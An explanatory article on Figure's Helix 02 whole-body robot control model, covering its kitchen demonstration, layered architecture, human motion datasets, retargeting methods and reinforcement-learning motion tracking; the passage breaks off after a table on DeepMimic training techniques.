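# Human motion data and whole-body movement in Figure's Helix 02 robot model

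## What did Helix 02 do in the kitchen, and how is it built?

Helix 02 is an AI model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body, from its legs to its individual fingers. The American robotics company Figure released it on 27 January 2026 with a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. Part of the model learned to balance and move by training on human motion data. In the video, the robot lifted the dishwasher door with its foot and closed a drawer with its hip, which at least one press report took as a sign of that training.

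Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure (2025) announced more than $1 billion in committed capital from a funding round that valued it at $39 billion. Its robots have worked in a BMW car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and BMW Group plans to use a newer model there for a logistics job.

### The kitchen demonstration

In a four-minute task, the robot walked to the dishwasher, took out the dishes, crossed the room, stacked them in cabinets, reloaded the dishwasher and started it. Ngo (2026) describes the same order of events in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot completed all 61 actions without resets or human intervention.

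Figure also states that the robot was not teleoperated, meaning that no person controlled it remotely. Robotics companies also use teleoperation to record training examples, with an operator performing a task through the robot many times. Figure's statement covers only the performance in the video and leaves open whether operators had earlier shown the robot how to do parts of the task.

Figure describes the 61 actions as loco-manipulation, the robotics term for moving about and handling objects as one continuous activity. For instance, the robot had to keep its grip on the dishes it carried while walking. Other examples are its use of a foot on the dishwasher door and a hip on the drawer, which Figure says it did when its hands were occupied. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* gives the same explanation but notes that Figure gave no error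 rate or number of attempts.

A person with a stack of plates would do much the same. Tangermann wrote in the Futurism article *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* that such "human-like flourishes" showed that Helix 02 relied on motion-captured training data. Motion capture records a person's movement with markers and cameras or with worn sensors. Figure used a broader term, "human motion data", which can also cover movement that software estimates from ordinary video.

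### Which robot was it?

Helix 02 is software, but Ngo used the name for the robot, and Tangermann identified the robot as the second-generation Figure 02. Figure's own pages suggest it was the third-generation Figure 03. Helix 02 uses cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, and Figure describes both as new hardware from Figure 03. When Figure introduced that robot, it said the palm cameras could keep an object in view inside a cabinet, where the main cameras cannot see it. The fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip.

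The robot in the kitchen was almost certainly a Figure 03, although the video's caption identifies it only as "A Figure robot". A robot without palm cameras and fingertip sensors could not supply the inputs that Figure lists for Helix 02. By January 2026 Figure was also retiring its whole Figure 02 fleet following the release of Figure 03, as it announced in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. 112.ua reproduced Figure's social media post about the retirement, dated 19 November 2025, ten weeks before the kitchen video came out.

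Tangermann's mistake may have come from an earlier video. In September 2025, Figure showed a robot loading a dishwasher under the control of the first Helix model. Red Hot Cyber's *Figure 02, the robot that loads the dishwasher with precision* (2025) identified that robot as a Figure 02.

### Walking and grasping as separate problems

Engineers have traditionally given a robot one controller for walking and another for handling objects. A state machine, a set of hand-written rules, switches between them, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and then walks again. Figure calls these handoffs slow and brittle. Walking and handling objects are hard to separate because picking up something heavy shifts the robot's balance, so it has to adjust its legs, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach. Many humanoids that dance or jump on video avoid this problem by replaying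 a movement that engineers planned in advance, with little feedback from the surroundings. If an object is not in the expected place, the movement fails.

Instead of writing the rules by hand, engineers can use machine learning to train a policy, a network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. They can train the policy to imitate recorded examples, such as those from teleoperation. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, a numerical reward measures how well each one worked, and training adjusts the network over many trials towards actions that score higher.

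A robot that learned to walk this way would fall thousands of times, so engineers usually run the trials in simulation, using a computer model of the robot and the physics around it. A simulation can run many copies of the robot at once and faster than real time, but no simulated robot matches the real one exactly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Booster Gym* that reinforcement learning has made walking policies simpler to design and train, but that the many implementation details still make it hard to transfer them to real machines.

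Figure had built a walking controller along these lines for Figure 02. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation with thousands of Figure 02 robots, each with slightly different physical properties. A single policy learned to walk with all of them, over varied terrain and through trips, slips and shoves. It was rewarded for keeping to the right speed, using little power and withstanding disturbances. It was also rewarded for mimicking recorded trajectories of human walking, because a policy that only has to stay up and move forward may settle on a gait that no person would use. The resulting gait included heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swung in time with the legs. Figure was already training on human movement before Helix 02, but only for walking in this controller.

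### The first Helix

In February 2025, according to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company showed two robots putting away groceries together. Both ran the first Helix, which controlled only the upper body (the wrists, fingers, torso and head), with 35 independent directions of movement. Figure's *Helix* describes the design, much of which carried over to Helix 02.

The first Helix had two layers. System 2 (S2) was a vision-language model, a network that had learned from internet data to relate images to text. It had 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and ran seven to nine times a second. System 1 (S1) had 80 million parameters and ran 200 times a second. Figure split the work because a large network handles situations outside its training examples better than a small one but reacts more slowly.

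S2 communicated with S1 through a latent vector, a list of numbers that encoded the current goal. Figure trained the two layers together on recordings of teleoperated robots. Whenever S1's output differed from the recorded action, the correction passed back through the vector into S2. This process determined what the numbers represented, without engineers specifying it.

On the robot, S2 and S1 ran on separate processors. S2 kept overwriting the goal vector in shared memory, and S1 read whatever version was there. That version was always slightly out of date, so Figure built a matching delay into the training.

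This model could not have made the robot lift a dishwasher door with its foot, because S1 had no output for the legs. Later in 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* described a version of Helix that also produced navigation commands, after training on first-person video that people had filmed as they went about their homes. These velocity commands set how fast the robot moved across the floor and how fast it turned, but they could not specify that one foot should rise and push against something. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, which accompanied the September 2025 dishwasher video, listed only hand skills, including separating stacked plates, passing a glass from one hand to the other and recovering from a bad grip.

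### The three layers of Helix 02

Helix 02 keeps S2 and S1, extends S1 to the entire body, and adds a new layer underneath, System 0 (S0).

| Layer | Updates per second | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Not published (7–9 in the first Helix) | The scene, and instructions in ordinary language | Latent vectors that encode goals |
| S1 | 200 | S2's latent vectors, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, body sense | Target positions for every joint |
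| S0 | 1,000 | S1's targets, the state of every joint, the motion of the robot's base | Commands to the motors at each joint |

S2 interprets the scene and the instruction and puts behaviours in order. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in September 2026, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, that Figure had started Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model, as it had the first Helix. S2's instructions have become longer. Figure's example for the first Helix is "Pick up the ketchup", and for Helix 02 it is "Carry the bowls to the counter", which involves walking as well as grasping. S2 does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

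That coordination starts in S1. In the first Helix, S1 received camera images and the state of the upper body, and it produced desired wrist positions and targets for the fingers, torso and head. The new S1 also receives the palm images, the fingertip readings and whole-body proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions and movement. This single network controls the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and individual fingers in the same step, 200 times a second.

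S0 turns these targets into motor commands while keeping the robot upright. With 10 million parameters, it is the smallest network whose size Figure has published. It also runs the fastest, because a robot that starts to tip has very little time to correct itself. Figure trained it by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, to follow more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. The company describes the result as "a learned prior over how people move while maintaining balance and stability", which means that S0 tends to reach its targets with movements that resemble a person's. Figure reports that S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code.

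The inputs that Figure lists for S0 cover the robot's own body and the targets it should follow. They include no camera images or language, so S0 has no information about where the dishwasher is or whether there is one.

### From an instruction to the motors

One of Figure's examples for Helix 02 is "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". The company has not published a record of the signals that pass between the layers, but its description of the layers implies roughly this path.

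S2 processes the instruction together with the view of the kitchen. It produces a latent vector for the first part of the instruction, roughly "go to that appliance", and updates the vector as the scene changes.

S1 combines the vector with the camera images and the current position of the body, and produces a target for every joint. During the walk, the targets change mostly for the hips, knees and ankles. When the robot comes within reach of the door and the goal becomes opening it, the targets begin to move an arm towards the handle, lean the torso and close the fingers. The same network produces both movements, so there is no rule for switching from a walking controller to a grasping controller.

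S0 issues about five rounds of motor commands for each set of targets it receives. If the door sticks and then suddenly gives way, the pull on the arm tips the body, and S0 detects the change in the base's motion and adjusts the legs within milliseconds. S1 can respond with new targets a few milliseconds later. S2 is slower than both. If it still runs at the speed of the first Helix, S1 produces 22 to 29 sets of targets for every update to the goal.

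Closing the door with full hands would work the same way, with different targets from S1. The robot has to raise one leg, push the underside of the door with that foot, and keep its weight on the other leg during the push. S1 can use the cameras to locate the door and its outputs to move the leg, while S0's training lets it keep the robot standing on one foot.

### Did the data produce the movements, or make them possible?

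Figure wrote that "all results are enabled by System 0", the layer that learned from human motion data. Tangermann makes a stronger claim, treating the foot and hip movements as evidence of what the data contained. The two statements fit different explanations of how the robot came to use its foot.

The behaviour may have come from the human motion data. The recordings would have included people nudging doors and drawers with their feet and hips, and S0 would have learned to reproduce those movements, which the robot then used in the kitchen. Alternatively, S1 may have learned from another source, perhaps operators who drove the robot through the task, to lift a door with a foot when the hands are full. In that case, the human motion data would only have made the behaviour possible, by teaching S0 the balance it required and perhaps giving the movement its human look.

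The published design is compatible with both possibilities. S1 sets the targets for the legs and S0 determines how the motors reach them, so a video of the movement cannot show how much each layer contributed. Determining each layer's contribution requires knowing what the 1,000 hours of recordings contained, what a network like S0 can learn from such recordings, and how Figure trained S1.

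## What human motion data was used, and how is it fitted to a robot?

Figure says it trained S0 on over "1,000 hours of joint‑level retargeted human motion data." "Joint-level" means that the data consists of joint positions over time. "Retargeted" means that someone has already converted the human movements into joint positions that the robot can reach. Figure calls the collection large and diverse but does not list its contents. It does name walking, turning, crouching and reaching as skills for which it did not have to design separate rewards.

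The term "motion capture" comes from press reports such as Futurism's, not from Figure's post. Figure has not disclosed where the recordings came from, how they were made, which activities they cover or whether the people in them were handling objects. It also has not disclosed whether the 1,000 hours include mirrored copies, in which software swaps left and right to double the size of a collection.

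Figure employs people to record movement. Its job advert for "Helix Data Creators" offers one-month contracts to wear sensors, guide the robot through human-like motions and collect training data. A later version on Fast AI Jobs mentions sensor suits and limb movements "required for motion-capture" over shifts of eight hours or more. In-house motion capture is therefore a plausible source of data for S0, but neither version mentions S0, and guiding a robot is a form of teleoperation, which produces examples that could have trained S1 instead. Figure also collects first-person video of people in their homes, and according to 华尔街见闻 it trained Helix 2.5 on a collection of human behaviour called Index. Figure has not linked the video or Index to S0.

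### Recording a moving person

Optical motion capture is the most accurate of the common methods. The performer wears small markers, several cameras track each one, and software calculates the markers' 3D positions and fits a skeleton to them. *HiPHI* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports sub-millimetre marker accuracy for a dataset recorded at 90 frames a second. Joint positions are less certain than marker positions because the joints lie beneath skin and muscle.

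Camera-based motion capture equipment is expensive and usually confines the performer to a studio. *IMU4D* (2026) describes the 12-camera system behind OMOMO, a dataset of people moving chairs, tables and other large household objects. The motion data company Uthana advertises recordings from a stage with 120 cameras. It cleans the recordings, cuts them into segments and labels them.

A suit of inertial sensors needs no cameras, so a person can wear one in an ordinary kitchen. Each sensor measures its own rotation and acceleration. Software adds up these measurements to estimate position, so small errors accumulate and the estimated path across the floor drifts from the real one.

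Much of the cost of recording motion with a suit is the wearer's time. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was offering workers up to $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits and virtual reality headsets and collect training data for its Optimus humanoid. At that rate, 1,000 hours of recording would cost $48,000 in wages, or several times as much if only part of each shift produced usable movement. With more than $1 billion in committed capital, Figure could have afforded to record all of S0's data itself, even at the higher cost.

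Video is the easiest source to obtain because so much footage already exists. A network finds the body in each frame and estimates its pose in three dimensions, but the estimate is partly a guess when one limb hides another or depth is unclear. *SituHOI* (2026) describes about 86 hours of activity in 16 indoor rooms, filmed with a single moving camera that also measures depth. Its processing method cut the average error in body joint positions, measured against motion capture, from 195.4 to 68.3 mm. Ordinary video lacks the depth measurements that helped with this correction.

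Small teams can now make usable robot data this way. Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026) contains 60 clips of dance, martial arts and acrobatics, 30.3 minutes in total. The company recorded performers with markerless motion capture or ordinary video and fitted their movements to the G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall from the Chinese company Unitree. Most of the experiments described below use the G1.

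Recording errors also make movement jerky. Ji and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in several collections. The 95th percentile was 709 m/s³ in Motion-X++, which comes from video, and 174 m/s³ in their own optical recordings. Some of that gap comes from what people were doing. LAFAN1, a motion capture dataset that includes fights and sprints, had a 95th percentile of 383 m/s³.

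The team then took three hours of motion from each collection and used the same retargeting and training for each. The policies trained on HiPHI had the highest success rate. Most of the team works for Noitom Robotics, which produced HiPHI, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### How large is a collection of 1,000 hours?

AMASS, a widely used archive from 2019, brought earlier motion capture datasets into a common format. Ji and colleagues put its length at more than 40 hours. Newer collections made with robots in mind are several times larger. NVIDIA's *Training Data* lists 142,220 movements by 522 actors in BONES-SEED, which the company Bones Studio recorded. NVIDIA's *Loading BONES-SEED BVH data* identifies them as optical motion capture. Bones Studio supplies each movement both as a human skeleton and in a version for the G1, so teams using that robot can download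 data that is already retargeted.

HiPHI is larger still, with 132 performers. *RoboMoCap* (Deshmukh, Tung and colleagues, 2026) recorded only 14 people, but they wore cameras on their heads and wrists, so the dataset also shows what they could see.

| Collection | Hours | Recording method | Were objects recorded too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFAN1 (2020) | 4.6 | Motion capture | No |
| AMASS (2019) | More than 40 | Motion capture | No |
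| Motion-X++ (2025) | 40.4 | Estimated from video | No |
| SituHOI (October 2026) | About 86 | One moving depth camera | Yes |
| RoboMoCap (November 2026) | More than 200 | Optical motion capture | Yes |
| BONES-SEED (2026) | About 288, half of it mirrored | Optical motion capture | No |
| HiPHI (August 2026) | 617.5, half of it mirrored | Optical motion capture | For 245.7 hours |
| Figure's data for S0 (January 2026) | More than 1,000 | Not published | Not published |

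None of the other collections reaches 1,000 hours, and the largest of them appeared seven months after Helix 02. Without mirrored copies, BONES-SEED has about 144 hours and HiPHI has 309. Figure therefore probably combined several collections, used recordings that are not public, or drew on video. If Figure counted mirrored copies, 500 hours of original movement would have been enough to reach 1,000.

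### Fitting a recorded movement to a robot

Copying the angle of each human joint to the matching robot joint, the simplest way to transfer a movement, fails because the two bodies have different proportions. Suppose a person swings a straight 0.90 m leg forward until the foot is under the edge of an open dishwasher door 0.50 m ahead. If a robot with a 0.80 m leg stands in the same place and uses the same joint angles, its foot is only 0.50 × 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44 m ahead, about 6 cm short, and could miss the edge of the door.

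Even if the robot swings its leg further, its foot will not quite reach the point where the person's foot was. That point is about 0.15 m above the floor and 0.82 m from the robot's hip, slightly more than the length of its leg. The robot has to stand closer to the door or bend its other leg to lower the hip. A change in the length of one limb can therefore require different joint angles throughout the body.

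Retargeting software calculates those angles. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, General Motion Retargeting (GMR).

1. **Match the skeletons.** An engineer lists which part of the robot corresponds to each main part of the human body, such as the torso, hands and feet. The software then lines up the two bodies in a rest pose, so that a given orientation means the same thing for both.

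2. **Scale the movement.** The software calculates a target position for each part of the robot, using the pelvis as the reference point:

   target = (h / h_ref) × [s_part × (part − pelvis) + s_pelvis × pelvis]

Here "part" and "pelvis" are positions in the recording, h is the performer's height, and h_ref is the height the engineer assumed when choosing the scaling factors. Each part has its own factor, s_part, because a robot may have short legs but long arms. The factor s_pelvis scales the distance the whole body travels.

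3. **Solve for the joint angles.** The software searches for angles that bring the robot close to the targets without exceeding the limits of its joints, a calculation called inverse kinematics. A first pass matches the orientation of every part and the positions of the hands and feet. A second pass starts from that answer and matches the positions of all the parts. Each frame begins from the solution for the previous one, which helps to keep the movement continuous.

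4. **Correct the height.** The software finds the lowest point that the robot's body reaches in the clip and shifts the whole movement so that this point touches the floor.

A planted foot can slide if the leg and the pelvis's movement are scaled by different factors. Suppose the person's pelvis moves 0.50 m forward over a still foot. If both are scaled by 0.89, the ratio of the leg lengths in the example above, the target position for the robot's foot also stays still. If the engineer scales the leg but leaves the pelvis's movement at 1, the target slides forward by 0.11 × 0.50 m, or about 5.5 cm. *SMR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of leg lengths to scale the travel of the whole body.

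GMR has no rule that prevents one leg from passing through the other. *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds rules of this kind to the search for joint angles. It rejects poses in which parts of the body overlap, apart from small overlaps that its approximations let through. It also limits how fast the joints can move, and holds a foot in place when the foot's horizontal speed in the recording falls below 1 cm/s.

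Even a clean sequence of poses may be impossible for a robot to perform. The robot might lack the strength for a jump, or its weight distribution might make it fall over in a pose that a person can hold. Gu and colleagues therefore used a physics simulation in the conversion. They trained 428 policies to perform human movements with a simulated G1 and kept only the attempts that reached the end of the clip and passed checks on accuracy, effort, speed and self-collision. Of 145,933 movements, 89,686 (61%) passed. *ReActor* (2026) and *Shooting for Contact* (2026) also take physics into account during retargeting. If Figure filtered its data in a similar way, it may have started with far more than 1,000 hours.

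### Does the quality of retargeting matter?

Training can compensate for some retargeting mistakes. A policy learns in a simulator that enforces physics, so it may find a workable movement close to an impossible one. To test how much training can compensate, Araújo and colleagues took 21 clips from LAFAN1, between 5 seconds and about 2 minutes long, and retargeted each to the G1 with GMR and two other open-source methods, PHC and ProtoMotions. They also used Unitree's retargeted version of the clips, made with an unpublished method.

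They trained a separate policy for each version of each clip, using the same training method and without adjusting the rewards. They tested every policy 100 times in the original simulator, 4,096 times with random variations in its physics, and 100 times in a second simulator using the software that runs the real robot. A trial succeeded only if the robot followed the movement to the end without straying too far from it.

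For 14 of the 21 clips, almost every policy succeeded, whatever the retargeting method. Large differences appeared in the other seven. The results for three of them in the second simulator, with the faults that the team found in the retargeted movements, were:

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree's version | Fault in the least successful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | The body sinks into the floor |
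| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% | The legs pass through each other |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | The waist angle suddenly jumps |

In one of the PHC dance clips, the body sank 60 cm into the floor, and the simulated robot could not follow it however long it trained. Some failures had a simpler cause, the clip's starting pose. One policy trained on a PHC version of a turn succeeded in 14% of trials when the clip began at its first frame, and in all trials when it began 49 frames later, from a pose the robot could reach safely.

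GMR is the team's own method, and most later studies also test a new method against older ones. Better retargeting helped in these studies, by amounts that depended on the movement. Gu and colleagues gave one fixed controller the same 400 movements from several retargeters, so that differences in training would not affect the comparison. The controller completed 90% of the movements with GMR, 92% with the method from *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) and 97% with their own. *RoboForge* (2026) describes a way to refine movements after retargeting, which raised success with an unchanged controller by 15.3 percentage points for PHC overall and by 20.2 points for the most extreme movements from GMR.

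Better retargeting helps less where existing methods already work well. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) also used a separate policy and 4,096 trials for each movement. Its faster method had success rates competitive with those of GMR and ProtoMotions, and its policies followed the movements about as closely or more closely.

In *Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the LAFAN1 experiment with 40 clips, including falls, which Araújo and colleagues had left out. With their method (UMR), 95% of trials of the fighting movements succeeded in the second simulator, against 79% with GMR. Success rates for falling and getting up were much lower with every version, at 35% with UMR, 32% with GMR and 47% with Unitree's data. In those clips the robot's hands, knees and hips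 touch the floor as well as its feet.

Most of these experiments trained a new policy for each movement, whereas Figure trained one network on its whole collection. In a test closer to Figure's case, Cao and colleagues also trained a general controller on BONES-SEED. Their retargeting improved the results by about 10% over the retargeted data that Bones Studio supplies. The advantage disappeared when the controller also received the original human movement during training, so a large training system can make up for some weaknesses in its retargeted data.

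### What a joint record leaves out

To close a drawer with a hip, a person shifts their weight onto one leg, moves their pelvis sideways until it meets the drawer, and pushes. A record of joint positions includes the hip's movement but not the drawer or the force, so retargeting it to a robot produces a hip swing with nothing to push against.

A movement can be impossible to copy if the recording leaves out an object the person used. Ji and colleagues give the example of "a person sitting in the air", where the recording includes the body but not the chair. Similarly, a counter carries part of the weight of a person leaning on it, so a robot that copies the pose without a counter would fall over. Objects also change how people move. For example, someone pushing a heavy box leans into it and places their feet differently from someone miming the action.

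Some collections do include the objects. KIT's *Motion #3797* (2025), an entry in a Karlsruhe robotics laboratory's database, lists a carton of apple juice, a large cup and a kitchen sideboard alongside the people. *OmniContact* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs each human movement with the object's position and rotation at the same moment. HiPHI does this for 40 objects weighing between 0.45 and 6.25 kg. Even HiPHI lacks measurements of contact force or touch, so a push against a drawer that sticks may look much the same as a push against one that slides easily.

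Recording the drawer is of little use if retargeting then moves the hip away from it. Most methods calculate the robot's pose without considering the object, and the 6 cm error in the dishwasher example would remain however accurate the recording was. Yang and colleagues designed OmniRetarget to prevent this. Their software places points on the person's main joints and on the surfaces of the object and the floor, and connects neighbouring points into a mesh. For each point p it calculates an offset L from the average position of its neighbours:

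L(p) = p − average of the neighbours of p

The software then searches for the robot pose that changes these offsets least, by minimising the sum of ‖L(human) − L(robot)‖² over all the points. If a person's foot is just under the edge of a door, some of its neighbours in the mesh are likely to be points on that edge. If the robot's foot stops 6 cm short, its offset from those points differs from the person's, so the software adjusts the hip, the knee and the rest of the body to bring the foot closer.

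The same calculation can adapt one recording to many situations. If an engineer makes a box larger, moves it or raises a platform, the software finds a new movement that preserves the relationship between body and object. Policies trained and tested on these variations succeeded in 79.1% of trials, compared with 82.2% on the original movements.

Yang and colleagues compared OmniRetarget with three other methods by training policies on 39 difficult movements. In carrying objects, policies trained with OmniRetarget succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 71% for PHC, 51% for GMR and 4% for VideoMimic, which was designed for videos of people moving over terrain. In climbing and other movements over terrain, OmniRetarget reached 95% and GMR, the next best, 79%. GMR kept the hands in contact with objects 99% of the time, but often by putting them inside the object, to an average maximum depth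 of 8.5 cm. The benefit of preserving contact did not appear in ordinary movements on flat ground, where OmniRetarget's data and Unitree's both led to 100% success.

OmniRetarget follows a limited set of points on the body, mainly at joints. When a person closes a drawer with their hip, the side of the pelvis touches the drawer on the surface between those points. UMR uses the whole surface. It first learns which points on the robot's exterior correspond to points on the person's while both stand with their arms out. When part of the person comes close to an object, UMR records the distance and direction from the skin to the object and tries to reproduce them at the matching place on the robot.

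Cao and colleagues tested this method on kicking, which is fairly close to moving a dishwasher door with a foot. Success was almost 100% with UMR and 83% with OmniRetarget, and the average error in the object's position was 3.8 cm with UMR and 21.5 cm with OmniRetarget. UMR also did better at carrying objects and climbing stairs, while OmniRetarget did slightly better at sitting on a chair. Success was a fairly loose measure in the kicking and carrying tests, because a robot could move the object even with its body far from the recorded pose.

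Fitting human motion to robot hands presents the same problem. *TopoRetarget* (2026) reports 87.5% success at spinning a pen with a robot hand, more than 40 percentage points above other retargeting methods. Its method does better because it keeps track of where the fingers touch the pen.

All of these methods need the object's position and shape as well as the person's movement. Figure could have used them only for recordings that included objects, and its phrase "joint-level" doesn't indicate that any did. Joint positions alone could still have taught S0 to stand on one leg while raising the other, or to swing its hips without falling, but not how hard to push a drawer.

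## How does a controller learn balance by copying human movement?

A recording of human movement contains the person's poses but not the forces that kept them upright. A robot's controller has to learn which forces to apply, and it can do this by trial and error in a simulator. The usual method is motion tracking, in which a policy is trained with reinforcement learning to follow a reference movement within the limits of physics and without falling.

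Figure says that S0 "learns to track human motion directly" but has not published the reward or the training code. Research on other robots and on animated characters shows that, in this kind of training, the recordings supply the movements to follow and the policy learns balance from the consequences of falling in simulation.

### Why an exact copy falls over

A robot standing still stays up only while its centre of mass, the average position of its mass, is above the area its feet enclose. *Whole-Body Geometric Retargeting for Humanoid Robots* (2019) gives this as one of the standard conditions for balance. The area includes the floor between the feet when both are down, but shrinks to the sole of one foot when the other is lifted.

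Suppose a person raises one leg towards a dishwasher door, moving the leg's centre of mass 30 cm forward. If the leg makes up 16% of the person's mass, the body's centre of mass moves forward by 0.16 × 30 cm, or 4.8 cm, and the person leans back enough to keep it above the other foot. A robot copying this movement might have heavy motors in its legs, with 25% of its mass in each one. Its centre of mass would move forward by 7.5 cm, and the person's lean would not make up for the extra 2.7 cm. If the person's centre of mass was 2 cm behind the front edge of the sole, the robot would tip forward.

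*HuB* (2025) gives motion capture errors and this difference in mass as reasons why robots cannot perform some recorded movements, especially those on one leg.

Even a movement that suits the robot's body needs active control, and a control policy trained for one body can fail on another. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained policies for a simulated 45 kg humanoid to run and do a backflip, then used them on a simulated Atlas, a 170 kg robot from Boston Dynamics. On a scale from 0 to 1, these policies scored 0.013 for running and 0.014 for the backflip on Atlas. New policies trained for Atlas from the same recordings scored 0.846 and 0.630, with only the joint rotations copied from the humanoid to the robot.

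DeepMimic came from computer animation. At the time, characters that learned to move by reinforcement learning often had strange gaits and flailing arms. Characters that replayed motion capture looked natural but could not respond to a push. Peng and colleagues combined the two approaches by rewarding a learning character for resembling a recording, and many later tracking systems for robots use the same method.

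### From a reference pose to a motor command

Training starts with a reference clip, a retargeted movement stored as a series of poses. At each step, the policy receives the state of the robot's body and a description of the pose it should be in.

*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) trains policies for the G1. The main policy receives the angle and speed of all 29 joints, the rotation speed of the body, the direction of gravity and its own previous output. From the clip, it receives the desired joint angles and speeds, and the desired height, tilt and velocity of the body. It also receives this information for the previous ten steps.

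To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers removed one at a time, retrained the policy and tested it on 1,024 movements it had not trained on. Without the desired joint speeds, which show whether a leg is moving up or down when a single pose does not, tracking errors rose by 7% to 15%. Without data from the previous ten time steps, errors in the position and tilt of the body rose by 38% to 50%. The robot did not fall with any of the policies during these tests. *RoboStriker* (2026), which describes a boxing robot, instead gives the policy the next three poses so that the robot can prepare for them.

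The policy's output is a target angle for each joint. A simple formula converts the target into torque, the turning force at the joint:

torque = k_p × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × current speed

The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a damper were slowing it down. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's main policy, the spring constant k_p for the knee is 99.1 N·m per radian. Suppose the robot is standing on a bent leg and the knee needs 40 N·m of torque to hold it up. If the policy used the recorded knee angle as its target, the spring would produce no torque at that angle, and the knee would sag 0.40 radians (23°) before it could carry the load. The policy therefore learns to set a target about 23° beyond the angle it needs. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the targets as a way to produce torque rather than as positions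 for the joints to reach.

Figure says that S0 outputs "joint-level actuator commands", which could be torques or target angles.

### How the reward works

After each step, the simulator compares the robot with the reference and calculates a reward. DeepMimic's reward for imitation is a weighted sum of four terms:

reward = sum of w × exp(−k × E)

E is the sum of the squared errors for one aspect of the movement, w is the weight of that aspect, and k sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

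| Aspect of the movement | Weight w | k |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.65 | 2 |
| Joint speeds | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Positions of the hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 |
| Position of the centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 |

A perfect match scores 1 on every term. If ten joints are each off by 0.1 radians, about 6°, the summed squared error is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the joint-angle term is exp(−2 × 0.1) = 0.82. If the same joints are each off by 18°, the summed squared error is 1.0 and the term falls to 0.14. Doubling that summed error to 2.0 would lower the term by only another 0.12, so a policy that is far from the reference gains little from a small improvement. *Make Tracking Easy* therefore uses a loose tolerance at the start of training and tightens it later, so that the policy learns the rough movement before the details.

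A movement can earn an almost perfect reward and still fail at its purpose. In the dishwasher example from the previous section, the robot's foot stopped 6 cm short of the door. With k = 40, that error reduces the term for the hands and feet to exp(−40 × 0.06²) = 0.87. Because the term has a weight of 0.15, the total reward falls by only 0.02. The formula measures how closely the robot matches a recorded pose and does not include the door's position.

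Newer systems use much the same reward. Liao and colleagues give equal weight to errors in the position, orientation, speed and rotation of selected body parts. They subtract penalties for jerky outputs, for collisions between parts of the body and for joints close to their limits. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also penalise feet that slide or press too hard on the floor. *HuMiT* (2026) bases the reward on the full reference movement but gives the policy only a compact version of it.

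The policy learns to balance because training maximises the total reward over a whole attempt, even though none of these terms directly rewards staying upright. Suppose someone shoves the robot with five seconds of a clip left, and it can avoid a fall by taking a step that is not in the recording. The step might reduce its reward by 0.3 per decision for half a second, whereas a fall would lose all the remaining reward. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy makes 50 decisions a second, and their training reduces the value of future rewards by 1% per decision. With those figures, the step loses about 7 points and the fall up to 92, so the policy learns to depart from the recording when that prevents a fall.

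Sometimes the recorded motion includes badly balanced poses. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a reward that gives tracking less weight for these poses, so copying them earns the policy less reward.

Most of these systems train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy can expect from the robot's current state. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, PPO makes that action more likely but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The critic can use exact information from the simulator, such as the friction of the floor, because the robot does not need the critic after training.

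### Falls, starting points and difficult clips

DeepMimic ends most attempts as soon as the character's head or torso touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the rest of the attempt. Without this rule, the character could learn to fall over and copy the movement while lying on the floor, because many of its joint angles would still match. Most of the data early in training would also come from the character struggling on the ground.

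Liao and colleagues also end an attempt when the height of a hand or foot strays too far from the reference. This rule matters for a movement like lifting a door with a foot. A robot that kept both feet on the floor would be unlikely to fall, but its attempt would end because it had not raised its foot.

Another technique is to start attempts at random points in the clip. A policy that always starts a backflip from the ground has to learn the jump before it can practise the landing, and a jump without a good landing receives very little reward. If some attempts start in mid-air, the policy can learn the landing while it is still learning the jump. Similarly, a robot could practise standing on one leg before it had learned to shift its weight and raise the other.

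Peng and colleagues removed each technique in turn and measured the policies' scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Movement | Both techniques | Always starting at the beginning | Continuing after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
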